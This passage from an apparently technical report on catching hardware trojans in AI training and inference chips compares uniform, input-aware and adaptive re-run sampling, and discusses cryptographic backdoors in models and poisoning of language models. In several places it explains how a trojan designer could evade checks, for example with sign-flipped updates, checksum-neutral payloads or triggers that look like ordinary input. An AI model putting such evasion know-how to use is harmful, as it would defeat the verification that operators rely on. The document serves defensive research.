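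The fingerprints have to match exactly, so every GPU must add numbers in the same order. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcing this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Srivastava and colleagues' training slowed much more when they made different types of GPU agree. Exact comparison therefore seems to add almost no training time when the GPUs are all of one type, but that arrangement is the least able to expose a trojan in the GPUs' design.

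In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the size of natural errors. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained the same language model on both. In one experiment, which was almost the same as spot-checking each training step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step to keep errors from building up.

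The largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. A checker that re-ran every machine's worst step and tolerated a 5% difference would have caught one machine out of 15. With a tolerance of 1% it would have caught six or seven, and with 0.1%, thirteen. The checker would also have to sample steps with large enough errors. Ma and colleagues show that on two of the machines, errors in one part of the model came in bursts, with none for most of the run.

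Errors of this size can still do damage if they accumulate. Without the corrections, the loss during pretraining stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted from those of the healthy machine. In later fine-tuning, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, and a few of these jumps ruined the model. An Amazon study of naturally faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

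### Injected faults

Natural faults are hard to control, so other researchers simulate them. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, fixing one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1. This produced about 600 million wrong values. Half were zeros, 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number", the special values that training software usually checks for. An alarm on those values would miss nearly all of the corruption at its source, although later calculations can turn some wrong numbers into special values.

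The harm from a bit flip depends on which bit it changes. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training a small language model. Only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the model's loss. In bfloat16, changing the fourth-lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number 256 times as large. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, the exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Accidental faults therefore tend to miss the most harmful bits, but a trojan's designer can target them.

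Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested a way of detecting faults that recalculates only a small part of each step. It has three components:

- The GPU calculates the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints. These are the numbers a language model uses to decide which earlier words matter for the current one. Xia and colleagues chose them because errors there barely show at first but do the most lasting harm of any in the forward pass, the part of a step that computes the model's output.
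- In selected layers, the system tracks how much the typical size of the numbers grows, and compares this between GPUs.
- It multiplies the gradients by 2^15 while the GPU computes them and divides them again afterwards. With larger numbers, a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink the value than to inflate it.

If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the system repeats the step before updating the weights.

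The researchers trained models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B and flipped four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values at a time. The table shows what share of 403 forward-pass faults raised an alarm.

| Values corrupted per fault | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The checks raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps and slowed training by 1.7% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen. The system caught every fault in the queries and keys. Faults in the attention weights, which the model calculates from the queries and keys, escaped just as often with 100,000 wrong values as with ten, so a fault's location could matter more than its size. Models trained with the checks still ended up close to fault-free ones, whereas unprotected training broke down under the largest faults. That is good enough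 for reliability, since most of the missed faults were evidently harmless, but it is much less reassuring about a trojan whose payload an attacker chose for its effect.

### How far the comparison with trojans goes

These errors most resemble hardware trojans in how they are triggered. Meta's faulty core and ByteDance's GPUs show that a chip can pass long tests and then fail on particular values, so passing a test is weak evidence about untested inputs. They also show that repeating the real workload finds faults that synthetic tests miss.

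Later computation can also mask a trojan's errors, as it does accidental hardware errors. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss differed from normal by less than 5% at first, and the difference then became increasingly hard to detect. Monitoring the loss would be a poor way to find a trojan with a similarly mild payload. Comparing the numbers at the point where the chip produces them is far more sensitive.

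A trojan in the design is in every GPU of that model, so all the copies can agree on the same wrong result. SDCHunter, however, works by finding the GPU that disagrees with the others, and Zheng and colleagues assume that faulty GPUs are rare and independent. They acknowledge that comparison cannot resolve cases where every GPU is wrong in the same way, and use machines known to be good instead. The Pentium bug is a better guide to design trojans, because it too was the same in every affected chip.

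Checks that repeat a calculation on the same chip have a related weakness. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues saw were erratic, so the second calculation usually gave a different result from the first. Xia and colleagues likewise assume that a fault will not recur in the same way. But a cheat code still in the data would trigger the trojan both times and give the same wrong result, though the check might still catch a trojan triggered by a count.

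Accidental faults are also not designed to avoid checks. AEGIS's checksum adds up each row, so a payload that raised one number in a row by 1 and lowered another by 1 would leave the total unchanged. A random defect would seldom do this, but a designer who knew about the checksum could arrange it. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' random vector would catch such changes, provided the chip cannot predict the vector.

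A checker also gets more chances to catch a faulty chip. Every fault that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU within seconds to days, and Zheng and colleagues found that error rates usually rise once a GPU starts to fail. A trojan can fire once and never again, so detection rates for natural faults probably overstate detection rates for trojans, even when the two are equally rare at first.

Accidental faults also make trojans harder to find. At ByteDance's rate, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have more than one incident a day, any of which could at first be mistaken for a trojan. The most useful test is to run the same input on other chips of the same model and on a chip of a different design. If only the chips of the same model repeat the error, that would practically rule out wear or damage and point to the design, though the design error could still be accidental, as it was in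 the Pentium.

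## Choosing what to re-run by looking at the input

A trojan that fires once escapes a uniform 1% check 99% of the time. An operator might do better with input-aware sampling, which makes a unit of work more likely to be re-run if its content looks likely to contain a trigger. The gain can be large if the operator guesses well, but a trojan's designer who can predict those guesses can eliminate the gain.

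### What a good score would gain

Suppose a program gives every unit a suspicion score, and the operator re-runs the highest-scoring share f of the work. If that share contains a fraction r of the corrupted units, the check catches each corrupted unit with probability r at full sensitivity. Uniform sampling at the same cost catches it with probability f, so the score improves the odds by a factor of

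r / f

With f = 1% and r = 50%, the operator catches a single firing half the time instead of 1% of the time. In a service that handles a billion requests a day and re-runs 0.1% of them, a score with r = 50% would cut the average time to catch a trojan that fires once a day from a thousand days to two.

The two-day figure assumes that each firing has an independent 50% chance of a high score. That may be true if the trigger can occur in many different inputs. But if the trigger is one fixed input, it gets the same score every time, so the check catches the trojan at the first firing or never, and r is the chance that the operator picked a score that is high for that input. Uniform sampling at 1% has a 50% chance of catching the trojan within 69 firings and a 95% chance within 299. A score used alone is therefore worse than uniform sampling when the trigger is a fixed input that an attacker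 sends often.

Scoring also uses part of the budget, because the program has to score every unit, not only those it flags. If scoring a unit takes 0.5% as much computing as running it, scoring uses half of a 1% budget.

Nobody knows r, which is the main difficulty. Measuring it would take a collection of units corrupted by real trojans, and no such collection is public. Researchers can measure r on trojans they built themselves, but the result depends on the triggers they thought of. For a time bomb, r is about equal to f, because the date has nothing to do with the input.

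### Why uniform sampling is hard to beat

A designer who knows the scoring rule will choose a trigger that scores low. If all corrupted units do equal harm, the best defence against such a designer is to make the lowest re-run probability as high as possible. Uniform sampling does this because the budget fixes the average re-run probability at p, and the lowest probability can reach that average only if all the probabilities are the same.

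For example, an operator who can re-run 1% of requests might re-run 5.5% of the riskiest tenth and 0.5% of the rest. Compared with re-running 1% of all requests at random, this makes a single firing 5.5 times as likely to be exposed if the trigger is in the riskiest tenth. But the trojan's designer can put the trigger in the other requests, where the chance of exposure is halved.

The same question arose in airport security after the US aviation regulator introduced a system in 1999 that used passenger profiles to choose whom to search. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this was less secure than random searches, because a terrorist cell could send its members on harmless trips, see whom the system singled out, and give the real mission to someone it had ignored. A chip designer usually can't test the selection system this way, but may not need to, because a trigger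 that looks like ordinary input is a sensible choice against almost any score used to pick inputs.

Input-aware sampling can still beat uniform sampling if the operator knows something the designer didn't. The designer must fix the circuit before manufacture, perhaps years before the operator picks a score, and can't react if the operator later finds a new way to recognise triggers. Keeping the rule secret protects that advantage, but a secret rule that has no connection with the trigger is no better than uniform sampling, because the trigger's chance of a re-run is still p on average.

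A secret rule makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the operator followed it. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) describes a solution for airport searches. The agency first publishes a commitment to a secret number, which fixes the number without revealing it. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A fixed formula combines the key with each passenger's name to decide who gets searched. The agency reveals its number in the evening, and anyone can then check the day's decisions.

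An AI operator could use the same method with requests in place of names, but should include a request number in the formula. Otherwise identical requests would all get the same decision until the key changed, so a cheat code that an attacker sent a thousand times in a day would have only one chance of being selected for a re-run.

### When some wrong answers do more harm

Differences in harm are a better reason to depart from uniform sampling, because the operator can use them without guessing the trigger. Suppose 1% of requests approve payments, a wrong answer to one of these does 100 units of harm, and a wrong answer to any other request does 1 unit. The operator can re-run 1% of all requests. The best way to divide the re-runs between payment approvals and other requests depends on what the trojan does and what its designer knows.

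If the trojan fires once and a prompt catch lets the operator undo the damage, the expected harm is h(1 − p), where h is the harm per wrong answer and p is the re-run probability for that kind of request. An attacker who knows the probabilities will choose the kind with the higher value. The operator should therefore move re-runs to that kind until the two values are equal:

100 × (1 − p₁) = 1 × (1 − p₂), with 0.01 × p₁ + 0.99 × p₂ = 0.01

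The solution is to re-run 99% of the payments (p₁) and about one in 10,000 of the other requests (p₂). The attacker's best result is then 1 unit, compared with 99 under uniform sampling.

Suppose each unit of work is re-run with probability p, and corrupting it does harm h. If the trojan keeps firing until a check catches it, it corrupts 1/p units on average, so the average harm is h/p. To make this harm the same for payments as for everything else, p has to be proportional to h. The operator therefore re-runs about half of the payments and about half a percent of everything else, and the average harm is 199 in both cases. Under uniform sampling, the average harm would be 10,000 for payments and 100 for the rest.

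A designer may also have no idea which requests matter. If the trojan is equally likely to target any request and fires until caught, one extra re-run of a given kind reduces the expected harm in proportion to h/p². The best allocation makes this reduction equal for both kinds, so p is proportional to the square root of h.

| Behaviour of the trojan | Payments re-run | Other requests re-run |
| --- | --- | --- |
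| Fires once, designer knows the probabilities | 99% | 0.01% |
| Fires until caught, designer knows the probabilities | 50% | 0.5% |
| Fires until caught, target chosen blindly | 9.2% | 0.92% |
| Uniform sampling, for comparison | 1% | 1% |

The gains are large here because dangerous requests are rare. If payments were 10% of requests and only ten times as harmful, using the whole re-run budget on them would only reduce the harm from a single firing from 9.9 units to 9.

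*Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009) reports a proposal by William Press of the University of Texas at Austin to select airport passengers for screening in proportion to the square root of their estimated risk. A passenger who seems 100 times as risky as another would be searched ten times as often. Selecting in direct proportion to risk finds the culprit no sooner, on average, than selecting uniformly, because it searches the same innocent people too often.

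It makes sense to re-run a random minimum share of all work, whatever the allocation. The estimates of harm may be wrong, and with the first allocation in the table, an error outside payments would almost never be detected. A minimum of 0.5% on every request still leaves enough of the 1% budget to re-run about half of the payments. A trojan that fires only on requests re-run at the minimum rate then needs 598 firings for a 95% chance of detection, compared with 299 under uniform sampling.

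The minimum is also needed because clean re-runs provide no evidence about requests that had no chance of selection. If every request has some chance, the operator can estimate the total number of errors by weighting each mismatch by one divided by the request's re-run probability. A mismatch among requests re-run at 0.5% counts as about 200 corrupted requests, and one among those re-run at 50% counts as two.

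### Unusual inputs and extreme activations

An operator could use a small language model on a trusted machine to score how surprising a request's text is, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the words. A trigger phrase made of nonsense would stand out. But the suspect chip receives numbers rather than text, and an ordinary sentence with a low score can still produce a rare pattern of bits. For example, a circuit that fires only when 20 particular low-order bits have certain values would fire by chance about once in a million times if the bits behave randomly.

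Extreme activations are a more direct clue to some trojans, such as the one by Amgain and colleagues, which is triggered by unusually large values in up to three neurons. A designer who expected this check could use a combination of medium-sized values instead. Recomputing the activations on trusted hardware amounts to re-running the unit, so a score that takes little compute has to rely on the values that the suspect chip reports.

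If an operator chooses which high-stakes requests to re-run by their outputs rather than their inputs, it can miss a trojan that changes those outputs. For example, if it re-runs only approved payments, it will never find a trojan that turns approvals into rejections.

### The largest weight updates

The best-studied selection rule comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a way for a model's owner to prove that they trained it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, which examples were in each batch and fingerprints of the data. A verifier computes how far the weights moved between successive saved copies and re-runs the Q largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

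They gave two reasons for the rule besides saving computation. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones overshoot the target. A forger who tries to reach a stolen model's weights without doing the training is likely to leave big jumps in the record.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon published an attack that constructs training data to fit a false record. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of it to work, and found that another worked only if the attacker could choose how often to save the weights. They then attacked the selection rule. In each epoch, their forger makes Q genuine updates with a high learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step), so that these updates are the largest. The forger fills in the rest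 of the record by moving the weights in a straight line, without training. With Q = 5, the verifier chose the genuine updates every time.

A random choice would have stopped this forger. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch has about 390 training steps. If the owner saves the weights every ten steps, there are 39 updates, of which five are genuine. Five random draws would all land on genuine updates about once in 576,000 epochs. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) has the verifier draw uniformly, using her own secret. Su and colleagues also draw at random, and only after the provider has committed to its record.

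A selection rule would need to pick what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset of updates, one that contains an invalid update whenever the run does. They consider finding such subsets an open problem. If a trojan can corrupt any single step, only the whole run is representative, because the steps after the corrupted one re-run correctly from the wrong weights.

A trojan in the arithmetic can't set the learning rate in the operator's record, so it can't use the forger's trick directly. But it can evade the rule more simply by reversing the sign of every entry in an update. This leaves the update's length unchanged, so the reversed update ranks no higher than the correct one. Checking the largest updates is still a low-compute way to look for crude payloads, such as flipped exponent bits.

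### The most vulnerable layers

An operator who re-runs individual layers could concentrate on those where an error does the most damage. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) looked for such layers in three compact networks that recognise traffic signs. They simulated a trojan in one processing element (a small calculating unit) at a time.

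| Part with the trojan | Pictures misclassified when it fires |
| --- | --- |
| Classification layer, which picks the highest score | 100% |
| ReLU6 layers, which limit numbers to between 0 and 6 | 68–91% |
| Max pooling (keeps the largest of several numbers), picture centre | 16–35% |
| Max pooling, picture edges | 8–12% |
| Convolution, normalisation and fully connected layers | 4–14% |
| No trojan active | 4–9% |

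The last group of layers does most of the multiplication, so protecting only the others takes little extra hardware. In one design, Sun and colleagues gave each vulnerable element two extra copies and took a majority vote. This added 6–10% to the chip's area, whereas protecting every element would have roughly doubled it. A second design needs only about 0.3% more area, because it adds just two checking elements of each type and a spare. The checkers repeat the work of one element per clock cycle and then move on to the next, so a full round takes 52 to 148 cycles.

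Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about the protection but can alter only one element. Without protection, the attacker would target the classification layer and cause every picture to be misclassified. With protection, the best target was the pooling at the edges of the picture, and misclassification fell to 9–14% with voting and 5–14% with the rotating check. The rotating check is good at finding an element that keeps failing, but it would usually miss a single wrong output because it is probably checking a different element at that moment.

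The ranking of layers depends heavily on the payloads. In the pooling layers, the trojan picked the smallest number instead of the largest, while in the convolution layers it only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode. As one would expect, the milder change did less harm. The more carefully chosen changes of Clements and Lao worked in every layer, so it would be a mistake for an operator to stop checking the convolution layers because of this table.

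Individual weights can be ranked in a similar way. IEEE, the engineering association, describes a study that ranks weights by how much a small change in each affects the model's loss. For example, adding 0.01 to a weight might raise the loss by about 0.05, five times as much. The researchers used the ranking to design six trojans that lower accuracy gradually, and they suggest that defenders use it to decide what to protect. Trojan designers and defenders can compute the same ranking, so a designer who expects checks on the top weights can target somewhat less influential ones.

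### Generating inputs that wake a trojan

Instead of waiting for a trigger to appear in real work, a tester can try to produce one. Flottes, Dupuis and colleagues (2015), in *On the Limitations of Logic Testing for Detecting Hardware Trojans Horses*, describe an influential early method from 2009 called MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence). It assumes that a trigger combines several signals that are each rarely at a certain value:

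1. The tester lists the rare signals in the circuit and generates random inputs.
2. For each input, the tester counts how many rare signals take their rare value, and sorts the inputs by this count.
3. Starting with the best, the tester changes one bit of an input at a time and keeps changes that increase the count.
4. The process continues until every rare signal has taken its rare value a chosen number of times.

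Some trojans trigger only when several signals take rare values at the same time. If there are three independent signals and each takes its rare value on 1 in 100 random inputs, about one random input in a million triggers the trojan. If the improved inputs put each signal at its rare value a tenth of the time, the chance rises to one in a thousand.

MERO needs the chip's list of gates, which a buyer doesn't have. A trojan may also be able to detect the chip's test mode and stay inactive. Flottes and colleagues put six such trojans into an encryption circuit design. Without the test mode, a commercial tool found a triggering input for only one. A modified procedure found inputs for five, but the researchers expect it to work less well on more complex circuits.

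In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to work without the gate list. They start from a public processor design that runs the same instructions as the suspect chip, or similar ones. They simulate ordinary programs on it to find rare events, such as a particular kind of memory error. A language model then writes a short program to cause each event. If the program fails to run or doesn't cause the event, the model gets the error report and tries again.

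They developed the programs on one open-source processor and ran them on simulations of two others, Marocchino and PicoRV32, which stood in for chips with unknown circuits. The table covers the events they classed as rarest, in which a signal takes its less common value or changes value at most 5% of the time.

| Processor part | Rare events | Events caused | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marocchino: fetching instructions | 78 | 62 | 79% |
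| Marocchino: decoding | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino: arithmetic | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Marocchino: loading and storing data | 107 | 85 | 79% |
| Marocchino: control | 86 | 74 | 86% |
| PicoRV32: whole processor | 101 | 86 | 85% |

For triggers that require several events in sequence, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% for fetching to nearly 100% for decoding and arithmetic. This is high for a tester who can't see the circuit, and it shows that knowledge of one processor transfers to another.

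It is much weaker evidence that the method would find a well-hidden trojan. A 5% threshold is very lenient compared with a trigger rate of one in a billion. Hasan and colleagues also left out signals that never changed while the ordinary programs ran, and a careful designer would probably prefer those signals. They measured how many events the programs caused, not how many trojans a comparison of results would have exposed. They expect coverage to drop on chips with features that the public design lacks. The processors are also small and general-purpose, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on an AI accelerator.

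An operator could mix such programs into the chip's normal work and compare their results with those of a trusted machine. The programs would run under the same conditions as everything else, so the chip couldn't detect them by checking for a test mode.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Cryptography puts a hard limit on this kind of search. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use signatures to plant a backdoor in a classifier. The altered classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker decides the output, and otherwise the classifier works normally.

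Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company could alter the model so that anyone with a secret key could get any loan approved by changing a few low-order digits of the requested amount. The bank would not detect the change by testing the model on a random set of applications. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that without the key no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds even if the searcher can read the whole altered model.

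A chip designer could build the same signature check as a circuit. Finding an input that triggers the trojan would then require forging a signature, so MERO, COVERT and any other efficient search would fail. Re-running real work would still succeed, because the attacker supplies the valid signature. Re-running a uniform random sample would catch each use with probability p, as for any other cheat code. Scoring inputs to choose which to re-run would help only if the signed inputs looked different from ordinary ones.

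Goldwasser and colleagues studied backdoors in software, which differ from hardware trojans in several ways:

- A software backdoor is part of the model. The trusted machine runs the same weights and gives the same wrong answer, so re-running finds no mismatch. If the backdoor is in the circuit, the trusted machine gives the correct answer.
- The signature method hides the trigger but makes no attempt to hide the checking step. A circuit for this is much larger than one that recognises a fixed pattern, so someone who could inspect the chip might find it. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights. These depend on the mathematics of the models, and the proofs don't extend to circuits.
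- A chip designer can build almost any trigger that fits on the chip, whereas an attacker who only poisons training data is more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels alone can't plant a trigger this hard to reconstruct.

Kaneko argues that training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is a way of learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process. In tests on four language models, the attacker could use and the defender could recover triggers with an easily learned key, but neither succeeded when the key was hard to learn. The result doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training, and a hardware trojan might do either.

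Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest averaging the model's answers over several slightly altered copies of each input, a defence that needs no detection. Small random changes would spoil a signature hidden in the low-order digits, much as input scrambling does. The attacker can respond by making a trigger that still works after changes of that size, so the operator has to add enough noise to disable the trigger without ruining ordinary answers.

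### What to record, and where

Input-aware sampling needs more records than uniform sampling, and these should also be made outside the suspect chip where possible. If the chip calculated its own scores, a trojan could give a low score to every unit it corrupted.

| Record | Component that should make it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, request number and time | A gateway that passes requests to the chip | Preserves the input before a trojan can alter it |
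| Score, version of the rule and re-run probability, for every unit | A separate trusted processor | Shows how the operator made the choice and allows correct weighting of mismatches |
| Starting weights, optimiser state, batch list and settings | The storage server, with fingerprints | Lets the trusted machine repeat a training step |
| Output | The gateway, from the data that leave the chip | Prevents the chip from recording one answer and sending another |
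| Secret key for the random draw | A random-number generator outside the chip | Keeps the draw unpredictable, and checkable after the operator reveals the key |
| Result of every comparison, including matches | The trusted machine | Supports estimates of the error rate and later changes to the sampling |

The optimiser state is the set of running averages that many training methods use to size each update. Su and colleagues keep it with the weights but exclude attacks that target it directly. An operator worried about trojans should include it when comparing fingerprints between one interval and the next.

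Saving the weights infrequently during training reduces storage, but it can cancel out the benefit of choosing individual steps to re-run. With 2,000 steps between saves, Su and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 1,996. But if a score flags a step in the middle of such an interval, the trusted machine has to repeat about a thousand earlier steps to reach it. The operator can avoid this by scoring each batch in advance and saving the weights just before training on the flagged ones. A trojan might notice the weights being copied and stay inactive for the next step, so the operator should also save them before many randomly chosen steps, without re-running most of those steps.

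## Changing the sampling as results come in

Under adaptive sampling, the chance of a re-run depends on what earlier checks found. A mismatch is evidence about the trigger, while scoring inputs requires a guess about it. Much of the relevant research comes from volunteer computing, in which strangers lend their home computers to a project such as the search for alien radio signals. A coordinator sends out jobs and has to decide which answers to believe. The methods developed for this do well in simulations, but they assume that most of the machines are trustworthy, and that assumption fails when every chip of a given hardware model has the same trojan.

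### Sarmenta's spot checks

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, considers a group of computers, called workers, of which a share f are saboteurs. A saboteur returns a wrong answer to each job with a fixed probability, which corresponds to the trigger rate q. With probability p, the coordinator gives a worker a job with a known answer. If the worker gets it wrong, the coordinator excludes that worker, discards all its answers from the current batch ("backtracking") and gives those jobs to others.

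Because of backtracking, a saboteur's wrong answers count only if it survives to the end of the batch. Its best error rate over n jobs follows in four steps:

- Each job exposes the saboteur with probability pq, because the job has to be a check and the answer has to be wrong.
- The saboteur survives all n jobs with probability (1 − pq)^n.
- The average number of wrong answers that get through is therefore nq(1 − pq)^n.
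- This is largest when 1 − pq = npq, which gives q = 1/(p(n + 1)).

Each worker receives about pn checks, so the saboteur's best error rate is about 1/(pn). At that rate, it gives about 1/p wrong answers however long the batch is and has a 37% chance of escaping detection.

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* simulates 200 workers doing ten batches of 10,000 jobs, with 100 runs for each setting. If p is 10%, each worker gets about 56 jobs per batch, including five or six checks. A saboteur does best by answering about 18% of its jobs wrongly. If 20% of the workers are saboteurs, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on the share of wrong answers, compared with 20% without checks. Even with 70% saboteurs, the simulated share was at most about 4.5%, partly because the workers left after exclusions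 each did more jobs and so faced more checks.

### Credibility scores

Spot checks alone rarely bring the share of wrong answers down to one in a million. Sarmenta therefore gives each worker a credibility, an estimate of the probability that its next answer is correct. If saboteurs can return under new names, the estimate after k passed checks is

1 − f/k

At f = 20%, a worker that has passed six checks has a credibility of 96.7%, and one that has passed 200 has 99.9%. If the coordinator wants 99.9% confidence, it accepts the second worker's answers immediately but also sends the first worker's jobs to another worker. Two matching answers from workers at 96.7% give a combined credibility of 99.88%, which is slightly too low. A third matching answer raises it to 99.996%. Most of the jobs the coordinator repeats therefore come from workers with short records.

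The table shows how much longer the work took when the coordinator wanted at most one wrong answer in a million, with 20% saboteurs and p at 10%.

| Method | Time, relative to no protection |
| --- | --- |
| Accept the first answer to collect enough votes | over 32 times (extrapolated) |
| Accept an answer when it leads by enough votes | 16 times |
| Credibility, with exclusion until the end of the batch | about 3 times |
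| Credibility, with saboteurs returning under new names | about 3.5 times |
| The same, with votes also counting as checks | about 2.5 times |

These are large gains, and in Sarmenta's simulations the error rate stayed below the chosen limit. But the combined credibilities are correct only if workers make errors independently.

### When every chip has the same trojan

*Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (Staab, 2010) notes that believing the majority makes sense if the sources are independent and few of them are malicious. A trojan in a chip's design violates both conditions. Two chips with the same cheat code give the same wrong answer, so the second answer adds no evidence, but the credibility formula would treat it as strong confirmation.

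Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, simulated 100 workers, 35 of them saboteurs who agree on their wrong answers. The aim was to keep wrong results to at most 5%. Accepting any two matching answers broke this limit when the saboteurs always answered wrongly and coordinated more than about 40% of their answers. A credibility system that treated each vote as a check stayed within the limit even when they coordinated all of them, because the coordinator discarded all of a saboteur's answers once it lost a single vote. This works only while the saboteurs are a minority, since chips that all have the trojan would never lose a vote.

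*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) suggests that the coordinator should also re-run some jobs itself when the workers agree. If it does this with probability t and no worker is honest, the paper's formula for the chance of catching a wrong answer reduces to t. For a fleet with a single model of chip, this amounts to uniform sampling on trusted hardware, and comparing the chips with each other doesn't improve detection.

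Exclusion has a similar problem, because a replacement chip of the same model has the same trojan. One confirmed design trojan casts doubt on all the work done by every chip of that model. An operator with 100,000 of these chips can hardly discard all of that work, so it needs to learn which work the trojan affects.

A shared trojan does help the operator in one way, because a check on any chip also checks the design. A designer who wants as many undetected wrong answers as possible does best with about 1/p wrong answers across the whole fleet, not 1/p per chip. At p = 1%, that is about 100 for the fleet.

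### Checks that a worker can recognise

Sarmenta's checks are jobs with known answers, and a saboteur who can recognise them will answer only those correctly. Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, describe making unrecognisable check jobs as an open problem. They change the credibility calculation to allow for checks that a saboteur might sometimes recognise, and they also count votes on ordinary jobs as checks. In their simulations, counting votes as checks improved performance and kept the same guarantee of correctness.

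Re-running real work avoids most of this problem, because the operator selects a unit only after the chip has produced its result. The problem can return when the operator investigates a mismatch by sending the same input to the chip again. A trojan with a little memory could store fingerprints of recent inputs and stay inactive when one of those inputs recurs. Another chip of the same model that has never received the input would have no stored fingerprint of it, which is one reason to include such a chip in the investigation.

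### Good behaviour before a date

Relying on credibility means assuming that past answers predict future ones. Sarmenta noticed a possible exception in simulations where saboteurs could return under new names. The error rate rose sharply for saboteurs who stayed beyond about 120 jobs, in later batches but not in the first. Sarmenta suspected that surviving saboteurs were benefiting from credibility they had earned earlier.

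Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Spot-Checking for Delayed Attack on Desktop Grid Systems*, study saboteurs who behave well at first. Voting alone works poorly against them, so the researchers add spot checks. The paper gives a formula for the lowest check rate that keeps errors within a limit, regardless of how long the good behaviour lasts or how often the saboteurs cheat afterwards. In simulations, this rate was almost the same as the best rate.

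A time bomb behaves the same way. Suppose an operator re-runs 1% of the work at first and halves that share after every month without a mismatch. After ten months, the operator re-runs about 0.001%. If a time bomb then corrupts 299 units, the chance of catching it is 0.3%, compared with 95% at the original rate. If it corrupts everything from its date on, the operator catches it after an average of about 102,000 units, compared with 100 at the original rate. Even for other triggers, clean results justify only a small cut in sampling, since T checks can easily miss a trigger rate of about 1/T.

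One widely used system for volunteer computing relaxes its checks on computers with a good record. It counts how many of a computer's results in a row have been confirmed by repeating the job elsewhere. Above a threshold, it repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and the chance of a repeat falls towards zero as the count grows. This is reasonable for home computers, most of which are reliable. But a run of correct answers should not reduce checks for trojans, because hardware with a rarely triggered trojan would usually produce one too.

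Sarmenta suggests two precautions that would carry over better. The coordinator can count only a worker's most recent checks, which caps the worker's credibility (at 99% if f = 20% and at most 20 checks count). It can also check more often towards the end of a batch, when a saboteur has little left to lose by being caught. The last steps of a training run should likewise get extra checks.

### What to do after the first mismatch

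Sarmenta's backtracking goes from one wrong answer to everything else the same worker did. For a trojan, the operator should extend this to work with similar inputs, work in the same layer and work done at about the same time. A sensible order is:

1. Save the inputs, outputs, settings and chip's operation counts, and stop the deletion of older records. Keep the chip powered, because a restart might reset the counter that triggered the trojan.
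2. Repeat the unit on the same chip, then on another chip of the same model, and then on a second kind of trusted hardware.
3. Re-run related work. The results of the repeats indicate whether to start with similar inputs, the same layer or nearby times.
4. Search the stored record for other units that meet the suspected condition, and re-run those.

Most mismatches will probably be rounding differences or defects, so the operator should wait until the repeats confirm an error before starting the resource-intensive searches. If the trusted machines agree with each other and the suspect chip's original answer was wrong, the table gives a rough guide.

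| Same chip repeats the error | Another chip of the model makes it | Likely explanations | What to re-run next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A design error, or a trojan triggered by data or a date | Similar inputs, from all chips of the model |
| Yes | No | A defect or trojan in one chip, or a count that only this chip has passed | Other recent work from this chip |
| No | No | A glitch, or a trigger count that has passed | Work from nearby times, and from other chips at the same count |
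| No | Yes | An irregular trigger, or a trojan that ignores repeated inputs | The same unit on more chips that have not received it |

If both chips repeat the error, the operator should also try a few unrelated inputs. If those also cause errors, that would suggest that the trigger is a date, or that the payload stays on once triggered.

### A worked example

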